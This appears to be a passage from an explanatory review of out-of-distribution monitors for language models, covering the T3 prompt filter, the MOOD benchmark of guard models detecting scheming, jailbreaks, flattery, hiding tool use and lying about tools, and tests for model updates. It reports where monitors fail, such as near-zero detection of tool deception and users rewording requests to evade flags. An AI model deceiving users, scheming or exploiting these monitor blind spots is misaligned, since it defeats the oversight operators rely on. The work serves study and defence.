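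Such gains can shrink on unfamiliar data. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) withheld up to 15% of a multilingual text classifier's predictions, starting with the least certain. This improved the remaining predictions less, and less consistently, when the texts came from new sources and languages. Neither study tested a feature-space monitor on a fine-tuned generative model.

### Unsafe requests that look typical

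OOD detection can also serve as a safety filter, on the assumption that harmful prompts look unusual. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) built a filter called T3 from about 40,000 acceptable prompts and no harmful ones. T3 uses three separate sentence encoders to turn each prompt into three vectors, and doesn't read the activations of the model it protects.

For each encoder, T3 computes four statistics about the prompt's neighbours. One is whether the prompt falls within the neighbourhood of any safe prompt, meaning the smallest ball around that safe prompt that contains its k nearest safe neighbours. The OOD score comes from a model fitted to the 12 resulting numbers for safe prompts.

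On OffensEval, a set of offensive social media posts, T3 had a false-alarm rate of 2.0% at 95% detection. The paper describes this as 37 times lower than the best baseline, a safety classifier at 75.2%. But the paper also reports a rate of 51.7% for Perspective API, a commercial moderation service, so the reduction from the best baseline is about 26-fold. On another dataset, CivilComments, Perspective API had fewer false alarms than T3 (14.1% against 17.2%).

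The safe prompts in these tests came from collections of instructions for chatbots, while the harmful texts came from other datasets. T3 could therefore have succeeded partly by recognising social media posts. Running T3 on harmless posts from the same sites would test this. Two of T3's four statistics also depend on the other prompts in the test batch, so results on a benchmark may not carry over to a single harmful prompt in ordinary traffic.

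T3 did much worse when harmful prompts resembled ordinary questions. On the BeaverTails and XSTest benchmarks, at a threshold that caught 95% of harmful prompts, it also flagged 78% to 88% of safe ones, depending on the benchmark and the version of T3. On pairs of preferred and rejected chatbot replies, every method the paper tested was close to chance. The preferred replies served as the safe data, but they contained profanity and often differed from the rejected ones by only a few words. However, T3 can detect some disguised requests, as it reached an AUROC of 0.98 on a set of harmful requests written as study questions.

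A request can be harmful without being unusual, because the harm may lie in what the user intends to do with an ordinary-sounding answer. A user can also reword a request until the monitor no longer flags it. A conformal threshold prevents neither problem, since it limits only the false-alarm rate on in-distribution queries.

### Adding OOD scores to a safety classifier

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* uses OOD scores to supplement a guard model. Commercial guard models have been trained on many known failures, so the researchers trained their own on about 85,000 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. They kept seven kinds of failure out of the training data and used them as test sets. They call the resulting benchmark MOOD, for Misalignment Out Of Distribution.

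The combined score is

S = S_guard + λ × S_OOD

with λ as large as possible without reducing detection of familiar unsafe conversations. The table gives the percentage of conversations flagged by monitors built on the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2, with a false-alarm rate of 1% on safe ID conversations.

| Test set | Guard model | With Mahalanobis | With Mahalanobis and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
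| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hiding tool use | 2.8 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Average of all eight sets | 38.8 | 44.8 | 45.7 |

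The OOD scores helped most with jailbreaks and scheming. They did little for insecure code or deception about tools, where the best monitor caught fewer than 10% of conversations. The benefit also varied between models. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen monitor with both OOD scores flagged 36.7% on average, slightly more than the 36.0% flagged by a 32-billion-parameter guard model without them. On the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, adding both scores raised the average only from 40.4% to 40.8%, while adding Mahalanobis distance alone raised it to 43.0%.

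The researchers also translated safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but with the Mahalanobis score added, it flagged 98.4%. Those conversations were unfamiliar but harmless, like the OOD queries that a medical model answers correctly.

Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Mahalanobis distance cut these false alarms to 7.6%, and average detection across all eight sets stayed at 44.8%. But those sets don't measure detection of harmful Swahili conversations. The new examples make Swahili less unusual, so the distance may no longer help catch harmful ones, leaving that to the guard model.

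### When the model changes

Further training changes a model's features, so a boundary fitted to the old model may not suit the new one. Salimbeni and colleagues used this change as a test for model updates. They recorded features for the medical exam questions after 500 training steps. They then trained the model further, ran it on the same dataset and measured how well the Mahalanobis distance separated the new features from the old.

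LoRA features responded to updates much more strongly than last-layer features. The paper's wording is unclear, but the last-layer AUROC seems not to have passed 0.8 until about 1,000 steps after version 0. If the old and new distances are normally distributed with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.8 means the average distance has risen by 1.19 standard deviations. A threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate on the old model would then flag about 32% of ID queries on the new one. The developer therefore has to set a new threshold as well as refit the boundary after each update.

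A company that buys access to a fine-tuned model could use the same test to detect an unannounced update. A hash of the weights shows whether anything has changed, while the distance also gives an idea of how much. The distance doesn't show whether the answers have become better or worse. As in the box example, two adapters can give identical answers with different values of Ax. A change to B in the last adapted layer can also alter the answers without altering any Ax, because the model computes every Ax before it applies that B.

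### Merged weights and hosted models

Once an engineer has merged the LoRA matrices into the model's weights, a monitor that reads Ax needs its own copy of each A. For Salimbeni and colleagues' model, with two matrices of rank 16 in each of 32 layers, these copies contain about 4.2 million numbers, less than 0.1% of the model's seven billion parameters. The software that runs the model must still give the monitor access to the layer inputs.

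A customer who uses a hosted model usually can't access its internal features. Salimbeni and colleagues acknowledge that platforms don't normally provide LoRA features through their interfaces. The customer can ask the provider to run the monitor, or use a separate encoder as T3 does. Because a separate encoder doesn't depend on the language model, it needs no refitting when the model changes, but it also can't detect the change.

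### Handling a flagged query

Instead of using a monitor, the operator could instruct the model to refuse questions outside its subject. *OffTopicEval* (2025) found this unreliable. On average, the models it tested accepted about 92% of in-domain queries but refused only about 64% of out-of-domain ones. Refusal rates fell below 50% for every model family when the out-of-domain queries were adapted to be harder to recognise.

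The right response to a flag depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do. A hospital might send flagged questions to a clinician, while a general help service might pass them to the original model and tell the user that the question seems to be outside the specialist model's subject. The monitor can't show that an answer is probably wrong, so the service should not tell the user that it is. Accepted answers need separate checks, since most errors in the earlier example came from familiar queries.

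Operators should also review a sample of flagged queries. Harmless queries that the model answers well can go into the fine-tuning reference data, as the Swahili conversations did. Some of these should go into a new calibration set, because refitting the boundary changes the scores.

To find out whether flags predict errors, the operator can have experts grade random samples of flagged and accepted answers. If 15.5% of flagged answers and 10.3% of accepted ones are wrong, as in the earlier example, the operator would need about 650 graded answers from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
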